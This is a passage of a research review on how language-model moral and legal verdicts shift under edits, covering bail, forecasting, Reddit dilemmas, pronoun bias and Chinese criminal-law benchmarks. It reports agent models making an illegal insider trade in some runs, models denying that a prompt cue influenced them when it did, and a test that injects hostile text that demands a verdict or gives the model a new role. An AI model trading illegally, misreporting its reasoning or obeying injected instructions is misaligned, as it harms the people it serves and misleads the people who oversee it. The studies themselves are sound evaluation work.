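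The classifier agreed with the Court in 81.6% of test cases. It identified 93.3% of the real violations, and 81.4% of its "violation" verdicts were correct. These figures imply that about a quarter of its verdicts were "no violation" and that about 18% of those were wrong. If the 500 cases were typical, paraphrase flipped about one verdict in six overall. If half of the "no violation" verdicts flipped, at least about 64% of those flips replaced a correct verdict with an incorrect one.

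This method uses the classifier's internals to decide where to edit, but it does not optimise the wording. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its three paraphrases without information about how they affected the verdict. A search guided by that information might have flipped more than half of the "no violation" verdicts. The method also requires the model's attention weights, which companies generally do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

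Some flips may have come from faulty paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same, but concede that they may have missed some errors. The design called for about 16,500 paraphrases, so a few mistakes would be unsurprising. In one printed example, "the first applicant" becomes "the primary petitioner". The facts are the same, but "applicant" is the Court's standard term, and a classifier trained on the Court's documents may change its verdict because the wording is unfamiliar. Such a flip would still be an error, but it would be weak evidence of how the classifier handles cases written in the Court's normal style.

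### Bail decisions and the order of verdicts

The second legal test used material edits. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had collected criminal records to investigate COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 of these records and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each defendant should get bail. The question included the defendant's age, sex, current charge, previous convictions and juvenile charges.

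For every defendant, they created five variants with a worse record and five with a better one. Each variant changed one or two items, for example by adding a previous crime or by replacing a felony with a misdemeanour, a less serious offence in American law. Age and sex stayed the same.

A worse record is a reason to refuse bail, so worsening a record may change the verdict from granting bail to refusing it, but should never do the reverse. In this rule, *P* is the condition that two records differ only in that one is worse, and *Q* is the requirement that the worse record does not receive the more favourable verdict. The test therefore checks the order of the verdicts, not whether they stay the same. A flip rate would be the wrong measure because it would count justified changes as failures.

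To keep the test sound, Fluri and colleagues asked whether the defendant should get bail, not whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, as earlier studies had. They reasoned that, past some point, an extra crime might conceivably lower the true probability of reoffending, whereas granting bail because of an extra crime is plainly unfair. In their online summary, they argue that simple moral rules are much more useful for comparing decisions than for judging a single one. People who disagree about whether a particular defendant deserves bail can still agree that another felony should not improve the defendant's chances.

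At temperature zero, GPT-3.5-turbo broke the rule for 78 of the 1,560 defendants, or 5%. Most of these violations were mild. The prompt required a yes or a no, but the model was sometimes undecided or left the decision to the judge, and the researchers counted a change from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record as a violation. The answer reversed completely for only ten defendants, from "no" to "yes" in three cases and from "yes" to "no" in seven. A change from "yes" to "no" breaks the rule when the variant has the better record. The paper's main text describes all 5% as bail refusals that changed when the record got worse, which does not match this breakdown.

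Each defendant also had ten variants, and the count includes every defendant with at least one violation. If each of the 78 defendants had only one, the model broke the rule in 0.5% of comparisons. At temperature 0.5 the count fell to 21 defendants, with two complete reversals. The researchers did not repeat identical questions as a control in the bail experiment, so noise may account for some of the violations. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to how few facts each record contains, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple rule. They argue that even one defendant who would be better off with more crimes is unacceptable in a real court.

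### Prompting a model to be consistent

If a model breaks a rule, a prompt that tells it to follow the rule might help. Fluri and colleagues tested this on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and asked whether improvement on one rule carried over to others. They used three rules about probabilities:

- **Negation:** The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to 1.
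- **Paraphrase:** Four wordings of one question must receive the same probability.
- **Bayes' rule:** For two events A and B, the probability of A given B, multiplied by the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, multiplied by the probability of A.

A strong violation is larger than 0.2. For paraphrase, the highest and lowest of the four forecasts must differ by more than 20 percentage points. A fourth rule covered quantities that can only move in one direction over time, such as sporting records. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated it on 42% of questions and GPT-4 on 16%, but this rule was not part of the prompting experiment.

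One prompt told the model to write down the opposite question first and make sure its two answers added up to 1. Another told it to reduce the question to a short standard version and answer that. The table shows the share of strong violations at temperature zero.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
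| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard version | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard version | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

Writing the opposite question made both models much more consistent on negation but less consistent on paraphrases. The standard version did not improve paraphrase consistency either, partly because the model did not always reduce different wordings to the same question.

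Fluri and colleagues rightly call the first result only a small piece of evidence. The paraphrase test had 104 questions, so GPT-4's increase in violations from 12.5% to 17.3% was from 13 questions to 18. At temperature 0.5, the same prompt reduced GPT-4's paraphrase violations from 15 to 10. The experiment therefore does not show that better negation consistency harms paraphrase consistency, but it gives no sign of a reliable benefit either.

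A tester can check only a limited number of rules. If improvement on those rules does not carry over to others, a model can learn to follow them and still break the ones that were not tested. Researchers who later trained models for stability faced the same problem.

### Limits and the age of the models

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests relied on random sampling. As models improve, violations may become so rare that only a directed search can find them, and the researchers do not know whether any search can find the important ones efficiently.

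Another limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases of the forecasting questions and then answered them. A model may do better on text that resembles its own output, so Fluri and colleagues conclude that such tests probably underestimate the error rate. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it would be on questions from another source, though a failure still counts as an error.

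The human-rights result comes from a 2020 BERT model, and Fluri and colleagues caution that it may not transfer to models such as GPT-4. The language models in the other tests, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are now obsolete too. In 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* gave 13 June 2024 as the last day of access to both. Microsoft's *Model retirements* listed 27 January 2025 as the retirement date for that version of GPT-3.5-turbo on its own cloud service. The GPT-4 version lasted longer than planned. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make, includes it among the models that OpenAI was about to withdraw.

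The 5% for bail and the forecasting percentages are therefore historical results, and outside researchers probably can no longer repeat those tests on the same models. The chess results are easier to reproduce because Leela is open-source and Fluri and colleagues published their code, positions and settings.

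## Moral cases rewritten by language models, 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 human-rights test, GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased one fact of a case at a time. Researchers have since used language models to edit thousands of whole moral stories, including features that word substitution could not change, such as who narrates the story. In one experiment, three models made the same choice in all 27,000 trials, but in another, a change of wording moved a model from almost never taking an action to almost always taking it.

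### How a language model writes the edits

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

1. Collect cases. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge who was at fault. The posts date from January to March 2025, which makes it less likely that the tested models had seen them in training.
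2. Write an instruction for each kind of edit, naming the feature to change and the features to keep. The instruction for changing a trivial detail suggests the weather or the time of day and forbids any change to relationships, intentions or outcomes.
3. Limit the length of the edit. An added sentence could have at most 20 tokens, and a deletion could remove at most about a tenth of the text.
4. Give the instruction to a model that is not itself under test. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the proposer. The researchers kept it out of the test because a model may favour text in its own style.
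5. Run each unedited case several times. Each model judged every post three times, and its most frequent verdict became the baseline. Where three runs gave three different verdicts, the researchers dropped the case.
6. Run the edited cases and count the flips.

With eleven edits per post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B made a total of 129,156 judgments. All four models now have successors.

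Gemini was instructed to limit what it changed but could fail to follow those instructions, so two reviewers read 100 of the roughly 30,000 edited posts. Both found that all 100 kept the core conflict, and both gave an overall pass to 94. They agreed much less on whether an edit had changed something it shouldn't have. One flagged 19 edits and the other 8, and their 75% agreement implies that only one edit was on both lists. At least one reviewer therefore saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100 edits, although most of these changes were minor, such as a shift in tone.

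A perfect score for preserving the conflict in a sample of 100 edits also doesn't show that every edit preserved it. If 3% of all the edits had altered the conflict, a sample of that size would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time. A 3% error rate would matter for edits that flip only 7.5% of verdicts. One published example is questionable because Gemini deleted a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where those details might well affect the verdict.

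### Filling in a causal template

A template gives the proposer less freedom than free rewriting does to decide how a change enters the story. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew a diagram of the causes in a moral dilemma and asked GPT-4 to fill in the blanks. These included a person, an action, the good it would do, the harm involved and other possible causes of that harm. The researchers then joined the pieces into stories.

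The template varies whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, whether the harm is avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the person acts or fails to prevent someone else's action. These three settings give eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios produced 400 stories. In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it. In one version, the residents would keep the park if she did nothing, while in another they would lose it anyway because of a city mandate. The rest of the text is identical, so the two versions form a minimal pair.

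These edits are material, and people responded to them only weakly. In a test of 80 stories, people rated the action 0.24 points less permissible on a five-point scale when the harm was avoidable, and 0.09 points less when it was a means. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 shifted in the same directions. Fränken and colleagues did not try varying an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, though a template could do this just as cleanly.

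Cases generated from a template still need checking. GPT-4, which was also one of the two models under test, often confused means with side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that stage. This confusion suggests that filling in a template is not fully separate from the ability that the finished story tests, although Fränken and colleagues argue that a model can do the first without having the second. In the versions where Noor fails to act, the template also adds a colleague who does the renovating, so those versions differ from the others in more than one feature.

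Template stories are also stiff and contain only the variations that someone planned. Reddit posts are more like the questions people really ask, but an editor can more easily change something important in them by accident.

### What flipped verdicts on the Reddit posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used three surface edits, two point-of-view edits and six persuasion edits. The point-of-view edits retell the post without forum slang, one in the first person and the other as a neutral story about "the main person". Each persuasion edit adds a sentence that makes the narrator look better or worse.

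The table shows the flip rates. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how many flips noise alone would cause, which is one third to two thirds of the figure in the previous column.

| Model | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Baseline runs not unanimous | Flips expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
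| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 2.8% to 5.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that verdict flips after surface edits are largely noise seems to hold only for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when given identical text, yet surface edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, and noise would explain at most about 2.6%. Trivial edits probably have a small but real effect on the verdicts of the more consistent models.

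Flips were most common when the baseline verdict blamed no one or everyone. The reported flip rates are 54.0% for "no one at fault", 50.6% for "all at fault", 29.8% for "self at fault" and 8.9% for "other at fault". These rates are doubtful because they don't match the reported overall rate of 12.4%. "Other at fault" made up 55.6% of baseline verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall rate of at least about 18%. The order of the four rates fits the finding that models flip more often on cases where their repeated answers vary.

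The persuasion edits are not clearly irrelevant. A narrator who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives evidence about their conduct, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the verdict may then be reasonable. Adding that other people blamed the narrator moved verdicts towards blame by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift of this kind.

Adding a claim of innocence increased "self at fault" verdicts by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. After Gemini replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

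Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-justification as a sign of low credibility. Another possible explanation is that the edits also removed remorse, which can be a reason to judge someone less harshly. The edit instruction required Gemini to remove any statement that contradicted the claim of innocence, and in one published example Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" as well as adding self-justification.

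### Did the point-of-view edits also change the question?

The point-of-view edits had the largest effect in the study, but they changed the question as well as the story. The prompt for the original posts required one of the forum's abbreviations as a verdict on whether the poster was "the asshole". The prompt for the first-person retellings used labels such as "At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault", and the one for the third-person retellings used another set, including "Main_At_Fault". The labels have similar definitions, but someone can be at fault through an honest mistake without being an asshole.

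In a separate experiment, the researchers took 100 unedited posts and changed only how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the answers. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

Both figures are close to the 24.3% for point of view, but the comparison is rough. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1, so fragile cases were more common than in the full collection. The same format changes would probably have flipped fewer verdicts in the full collection. The 24.3% also measures the combined effect of a new narrator and a new question, so it does not show that changing the narrator had an effect by itself. A tester could separate the two effects by asking the neutral question about the original posts and the forum's question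 about the retellings.

The format results are strong evidence of instability on their own, because moving an instruction does not change the wording of the case and so cannot alter a morally relevant fact. Agreement between the structured formats was only 67.6% across 1,200 edited and unedited texts.

Agreement fell further when a model received the story with no instructions. The share of answers that blamed the narrator dropped from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the answers on unedited posts were classified as giving no verdict. Some of this drop may come from how another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts. That model matched two human annotators on only 47.5% and 55.9% of 59 sampled answers, while the annotators agreed with each other on 67.8%.

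Longer reasoning before the verdict made the models only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. The rate was 58.6% for DeepSeek's standard model and 61.3% for its reasoning model.

### Changing only the subject of a sentence

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) is a more tightly controlled study that changed little more than the grammatical subject. The researchers started with 550 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of labelled moral judgments. Half were fair claims, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and half were unfair. They made 26 variants of each sentence by replacing "I" with another pronoun or a name, or by adding a phrase such as "as a man", which gave 14,850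 sentences including the originals.

They first had Llama 3.3 70B convert the pronouns, but it made errors, so they checked and corrected 3,850 sentences by hand, covering the originals and the six basic conversions of each. The sentences were short enough to check them all, whereas the Reddit study could check only a small sample of its long posts.

Nine models classified every sentence as fair or unfair. Fernandes and colleagues analysed Grok 4 Fast Reasoning most closely because it was the most accurate, at 76.0% on average. The model was 19.6% more likely to judge a sentence fair when the subject was one non-binary person, described in the third person. It was 22.9% more likely to judge a sentence unfair when the sentence addressed a group of men as "you".

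This bias consistently favours one group, but it barely showed in the accuracy figures. Accuracy was 73.7% for sentences marked as non-binary and 74.6% for those marked as male, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the sentences are truly fair, so a model that leans towards "fair" gets more of that half right and more of the other half wrong.

The added phrases are not perfectly neutral, since "As a man, I deserve a raise" can suggest that being a man is part of why the speaker deserves it, which would make the claim less fair. But similar phrases about non-binary people had the opposite effect, so awkward wording alone cannot explain the pattern. Random noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would not keep favouring the same group.

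### Insider trading and the meaning of zero

Researchers have also tested models as agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. The verdict is then the action the model takes. In a scenario published by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in 2024, a model manages a company's investments, receives an inside tip and must decide whether to trade on it illegally.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) changed the names of the company, manager, stock and AI system in this scenario, as well as the tool names, formatting and wording, while keeping the decision and its trade-offs the same. They ran each version 300 times on seven models. The spread in the table is the gap between the highest and lowest violation rates across all versions.

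| Model | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 0 |

Noise explains only a small part of the four large spreads. When the researchers ran the same text in six batches of 300, the violation rate varied by 3 to 10 points.

Wording had by far the strongest effect. Libert and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of change with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It exceeded 0.53 for changes of wording and sentence structure, was 0.20 to 0.25 for the company name and the formatting, and was 0.11 to 0.16 for the other names. A full rewording can also most easily shift the meaning, so it is the hardest edit to guarantee as irrelevant. The smaller effects are harder to dismiss, because a detail such as the name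 of the traded stock gives no reason to break the law, yet changing it affected the results.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues suggest that these models may reliably reject insider trading however the case is presented, or that they may have learned in training to recognise this published scenario and refuse it. If they learned to refuse this scenario, the refusal might not carry over to other moral problems. Every version kept the structure of the original scenario, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

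For their main study, Libert and colleagues wrote three new dilemmas in which both actions are defensible. In one, an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the required approval. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, the agent can disclose details of a data policy or only link to it. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of severity, which varied details such as the size of the spill or the price of the plan. The study ran every combination 100 times on each of nine models.

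The researchers' measure of stability subtracts noise explicitly. At one level of severity, let *s²* be the variance of the five wordings' action rates, *p* their average and *n* the number of runs per wording. The variance due to wording is

*s²* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

or zero if that is negative. They average this over the severity levels, divide by 0.30, which is the largest variance that five rates can have, take the square root and subtract the result from 1. Suppose that at every level the five wordings produced action rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The variance would be 0.10, of which noise would account for only 0.0025, and the stability score would be 0.43. A model that ignored the wording would score 1.

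Eight of the nine models had a spread above 50 points in at least one dilemma. The two largest spreads were 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4, although earlier models from the same companies had never made the illegal trade. These spreads are evidence against the companies' models being stable in general. The earlier refusals may still reflect more than recognition of the scenario, because the insider trade was plainly illegal, while the newer dilemmas were balanced by design. New scenarios in which one action is clearly wrong would help show whether models refuse only when they recognize the scenario.

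In 22 of 27 combinations of model and dilemma, the action rate stayed roughly constant or moved in a consistent direction as the severity rose. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a material edit and still be highly sensitive to an irrelevant one.

### Pairing each cue with its opposite

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) studied short cues that favour one of two options. One cue reads "I personally would prefer to save [group A]". Others cite a survey, a vague rumour or the user's happiness, or show three examples in which group A was chosen. They presented every choice without a cue, with a cue for A and with the matching cue for B.

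If *f₀(A)* is how often a model chooses A without a cue and *f_A(A)* is how often it does so with the cue for A, the effect of the cue is

*f_A(A)* − *f₀(A)*.

A negative effect is a backfire, because the cue has made the model less likely to choose the option it favours.

Pairing opposite cues shows whether a cue's direction matters. In one example, DeepSeek V3.2 had to save either five young people or six old people, and by default it saved the larger, older group. It saved the young in five of eight runs with a cue favoring the young, and in six of eight with a cue favoring the old. Both cues pushed the choice the same way, so the model may have been reacting to the mention of age rather than to the request. Testing only the first cue would have suggested that the model had followed it. Eight runs are too few to establish this for a single choice, but the full study repeated the comparison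 over many group sizes.

The Reddit study showed a similar pattern. Edits meant to blame the narrator switched 1,931 verdicts to blaming the narrator and 601 away from it. Edits meant to clear the narrator also switched more verdicts to blame than away from it, 1,404 compared with 938.

Blandfort and colleagues tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three tasks. In the first, models chose which group of people to save. The second used questions about social stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark, and the third used everyday value conflicts from DailyDilemmas.

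| Task | Average shift from a cue | Shift when the same prompt was run again | Significant effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

The backfire rates depend heavily on which models the researchers included. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects on the first task and 73% on BBQ were backfires, while DeepSeek almost never backfired. The written reasoning of models that backfired often mentioned fairness or discrimination, which suggests that they were overcorrecting against a request to favour one group.

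On the first task, reasoning reduced the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The models often inferred from the examples that the task had a hidden rule. Following such a rule may be a sensible reading of the instructions, so a shift caused by examples is weaker evidence of poor moral judgment than a shift caused by a sentence about the user's happiness.

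After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether this had worked. In 78% of trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. They describe this as a mismatch between stated and actual influence.

Some of the denials behind the 78% figure could be correct, because a backfire is a change in how often a model makes a choice over many trials. If a cue for A lowers the share of A choices from 50% to 30%, most of the trials that end in B would have ended in B anyway. The result also comes from only two models. GPT-5.2 denied the influence in 83% of its backfire trials on the first task and 75% on BBQ. DeepSeek had far fewer backfire trials, and in 92% of them it said that the cue had affected its choice.

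### Why the studies disagree about fragility

The studies disagree partly because they summarise their results differently. A flip rate is an average over edits, while a spread is the gap between the two most extreme versions. Suppose a model takes an action 5% of the time on the original text and on nine rewordings, but 85% on a tenth. The spread is 80 points, although only one rewording in ten flips the majority verdict. The models behind Libert and colleagues' 99-point spread and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 7.5% flip rate could therefore be more alike than those figures suggest.

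The kind of edit also matters. Adding a sentence about the weather barely changes a long post, while a full rewording replaces nearly every sentence. Cues add a request or a claim that bears directly on the choice. Blandfort and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences with similar grammar did not have the same effect, so a cue's content matters more than the presence of an extra sentence.

Some edits also change what the model has to judge. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) varied both the style of a question and the moral tension it raised, then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. They tested only small models (7 to 20 billion parameters) and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. This is not a flip rate, because two answers can recommend the same action for contradictory reasons. It is also unrelated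 to the 78% of backfire trials.

Models differ much more on some cases than on others. The same rewordings of the insider-trading scenario produced spreads from 0 to 88.7 points, depending on the model, but surface edits to the Reddit posts flipped 7.1% to 8.2% of verdicts for all four models. A single model can also vary from case to case. Libert and colleagues combine stability with three other properties into a score from 0 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policy.

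The ambiguity of the cases probably explains much of this variation. Libert and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two defensible answers. Blandfort and colleagues removed the "unknown" option from BBQ, so models had to choose between two groups even when the question gave no good reason to prefer either. A small edit can decide the answer when neither option is clearly better. Most of the Reddit verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable.

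The studies ran their models at different temperatures: 0 for the fairness sentences, 0.4 for the Reddit posts, 0.7 for the agents and 1.0 for the cues. Temperature can change a model's average behaviour as well as its consistency. On the unedited insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Repeating runs at one temperature, as Libert and colleagues and Blandfort and colleagues both did, can separate the effect of an edit from noise, but it cannot show how large the effect would be at another temperature.

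## Legal cases rewritten by language models, 2025 and 2026

A criminal statute divides each offence into elements, the facts a court must find before it can convict. An edit to a criminal case is therefore irrelevant to the verdict unless it removes an element. Moral stories come with no written list of the facts that matter, so investigators who edit them can argue about whether a narrator's remorse should count.

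The structure of legal reasoning also lets a tester choose which step to disturb. Lawyers often set out a judgment as a syllogism, with a rule (the major premise), the facts of the case (the minor premise) and a conclusion that follows from the two. Take a simplified law under which theft means taking someone's property without consent in order to keep it, and fraud means deceiving the owner into handing it over. Tomas takes a blue bicycle from outside a library while its owner is indoors, and he sells it the next day. That is theft, and it remains theft after each of these edits:

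- **Aimed at the rule:** The prompt now includes the fraud statute as a law that may be relevant.
- **Aimed at the facts:** The description now ends with "It was a fine day."
- **Aimed at the conclusion:** The description now ends with "A law student thought that Tomas had committed fraud."

### Imitating the mistakes of legal practice

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, tested models with edits aimed at these three steps. They based the edits on mistakes from real legal work, such as a loose synonym or a search that returns the wrong statute. A competent judge would ignore these mistakes and reach the same decision. Most of the edits are fixed sentences or substitutions from a dictionary that legal experts compiled, which gave the testers more control than letting a language model rewrite the cases freely.

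Each question gave the facts of a Chinese criminal case and four possible crimes, one of them correct. The three wrong options were crimes that lawyers easily confuse with the correct one, according to lists by ten law graduate students. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, three small open models (Baichuan2, ChatGLM3 and a Chinese version of Llama 3) and Farui, a model specialised in law.

The table gives the results for a collection of 3,323 cases. A drop of 10% means accuracy fell by a tenth of its original value, and a negative drop means it rose.

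| Target | Edit | Smallest drop among the five models | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statute for a similar crime added | 2.9% | 30.6% |
| Rule | Similar crime named in the question | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| Facts | Ordinary word replaced by a synonym | −1.3% | 0.2% |
| Facts | Legally important words replaced by legal synonyms | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Facts | Statutory elements of a similar crime added | 11.2% | 36.7% |
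| Facts | "It was a fine day." | −1.9% | 0.5% |
| Facts | "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder." | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Conclusion | Earlier similar crime by the same person | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| Conclusion | A pupil's opinion that the crime was a similar one | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Conclusion | The same opinion from a lawyer or judge | 19.3% | 44.2% |

Substituting ordinary synonyms or mentioning fine weather had almost no effect on accuracy, while edits with legal content lowered it much more. Opinions generally influenced the models more when the person giving them had more legal standing. An unsure model might have some reason to defer to a judge, but a pupil's opinion is hardly evidence, and it still lowered every model's accuracy. Opinions lowered accuracy most at the beginning or end of the prompt and least in the middle.

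The figures for added elements need more caution. This edit caused the largest drop among the edits to the facts, but its irrelevance is also the most doubtful. It adds the elements of a different crime to the end of the facts. If a model reads them as further things the defendant did, the case has changed and another answer may be correct.

A drop in accuracy also differs from a flip rate. If an edit turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 10% of the answers changed. The near-zero results for the weather show that it had little net effect on accuracy, but some individual verdicts may still have flipped.

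Hu and colleagues tried to protect the models by changing the prompt. Including two worked examples reduced the drop caused by added statutory elements from 31.3% to 3.2% for Baichuan2, but increased it from 12.1% to 27.3% for Farui.

### Testing stability and sensitivity together

Every edit in that study was meant to leave the answer unchanged, so a model could pass by ignoring every edit. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Knowledge is Power*, also includes edits that should change the answer. Its suite contains 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases, averaging about 135 characters. Each record lists the edits and the articles of the Criminal Law that apply before and after them. The model's verdict is the set of articles it names as applicable, rather than a single word.

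The researchers sort edits into two groups:

- **Should not change the outcome:** the defendant's sex, wealth or education, the level of the court, a paraphrase, an inapplicable statute, an irrelevant expert opinion, or an instruction to reach a certain verdict.
- **Should change the outcome:** the defendant's conduct, the amount taken, the harm caused, what the defendant knew or intended, or an exception such as self-defence. This group also includes changes that move a case across the line between similar offences, such as theft and fraud.

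Whether a fact is irrelevant can depend on the question. An earlier conviction does not help decide whether Tomas committed theft or fraud, but it can affect his sentence, because Article 65 of the Chinese Criminal Law requires heavier punishment for some repeat offenders. Chen and colleagues therefore list unrelated past behaviour as irrelevant and recidivism as material.

A test needs both groups, as three imaginary models show. In the last version of the case, Tomas pretends to be a mechanic and the owner gives him the bicycle to repair, so the offence is now fraud.

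| Version | Correct verdict | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Theft | Theft | Theft | Theft |
| Bicycle is green | Theft | Theft | Theft | Theft |
| Owner hands it over because of the lie | Fraud | Theft | Robbery | Fraud |

Model A never changes its verdict, so it passes the test with the green bicycle but fails the one with the lie. Only Model C gives the right verdict on every version.

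Chen and colleagues measure invariance as the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged. For material edits they define change alignment, the share for which *f(t(x)) ≠ f(x)*. This formula counts any change, even to a wrong answer, so Model B scores as well as Model C, although its verdict of "robbery" is wrong because nobody used force. The formula can also penalise a correct answer. A model that wrongly called the original case fraud, and kept that verdict after the edit, would be right about the edited case but score zero. The formula works when there are only two possible verdicts and the model judged the original correctly, but it works badly when the answer is a set drawn from hundreds of articles.

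An appendix to the same paper defines change alignment differently, as the average score for correct articles after a material edit. The researchers appear to have used this better definition, judging by the results. They tested one general-purpose model on the suite, GPT-5.2, with three prompts. They also tested LexGuard, their own repair system built on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored as follows.

| Prompt | Overall score | Change alignment | "Statute correctness" |
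|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| Step-by-step legal reasoning | 0.734 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Worked examples | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

Chen and colleagues define "statute correctness", the last column, as the share of exactly correct answers after a material edit. The numbers fit better if it is the average score after irrelevant edits and the overall score covers both kinds of edit. In the first two rows, the overall score equals about 62% of the change-alignment score plus 38% of statute correctness. LexGuard's scores combine in nearly the same proportions, and the third row is consistent with them. On this reading, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better after material edits (0.743) than after irrelevant ones (0.691).

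Neither figure measures how often the model changed its answer, because a model that was wrong both before and after an edit also loses points. Some of the pairs also differ in more than one feature. One published record adds an intermediary, an improper benefit and a voluntary surrender to a bribery case at once, so if the model answered wrongly, readers couldn't tell which addition it had mishandled.

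A further test added hostile text to real cases from two larger collections. The text contained an invented legal authority, a demand for a verdict, a new role for the model or a passage formatted like an answer. GPT-5.2 named the same set of articles with and without the added text in only 5.7% of pairs. This measure is strict, because the cases have about five applicable articles on average and a difference of one article counts as a change. Even without an attack, a model that reproduced each of five articles with a probability of 80% would repeat the whole set 33% of the time.

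The attack success rate is even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues report that 56% of GPT-5.2's originally correct answers became wrong, but only 0.8% of pairs were correct both before and after the edit. If both figures cover the same pairs, the model got fewer than 2% of the unedited cases completely right, and the 56% is a share of those. In a breakdown of LexGuard's results by attack, each success rate is calculated from roughly two to four originally correct cases.

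GPT-5.2's errors with similar offences were mostly omissions. When at least one of a group of easily confused articles applied, the model chose exactly the right ones 59% of the time. It missed an applicable article in 39% of these cases and chose a wrong one from the group in 6%.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Hardship stories are a natural test of a rule-bound decision, because they often sway people who should ignore them. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no such effect in language models. They wrote nine cases about loans, emergency medicine and university grade appeals, each with explicit rules that settle the answer. In one case, a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant has 672. The case has three kinds of variant:

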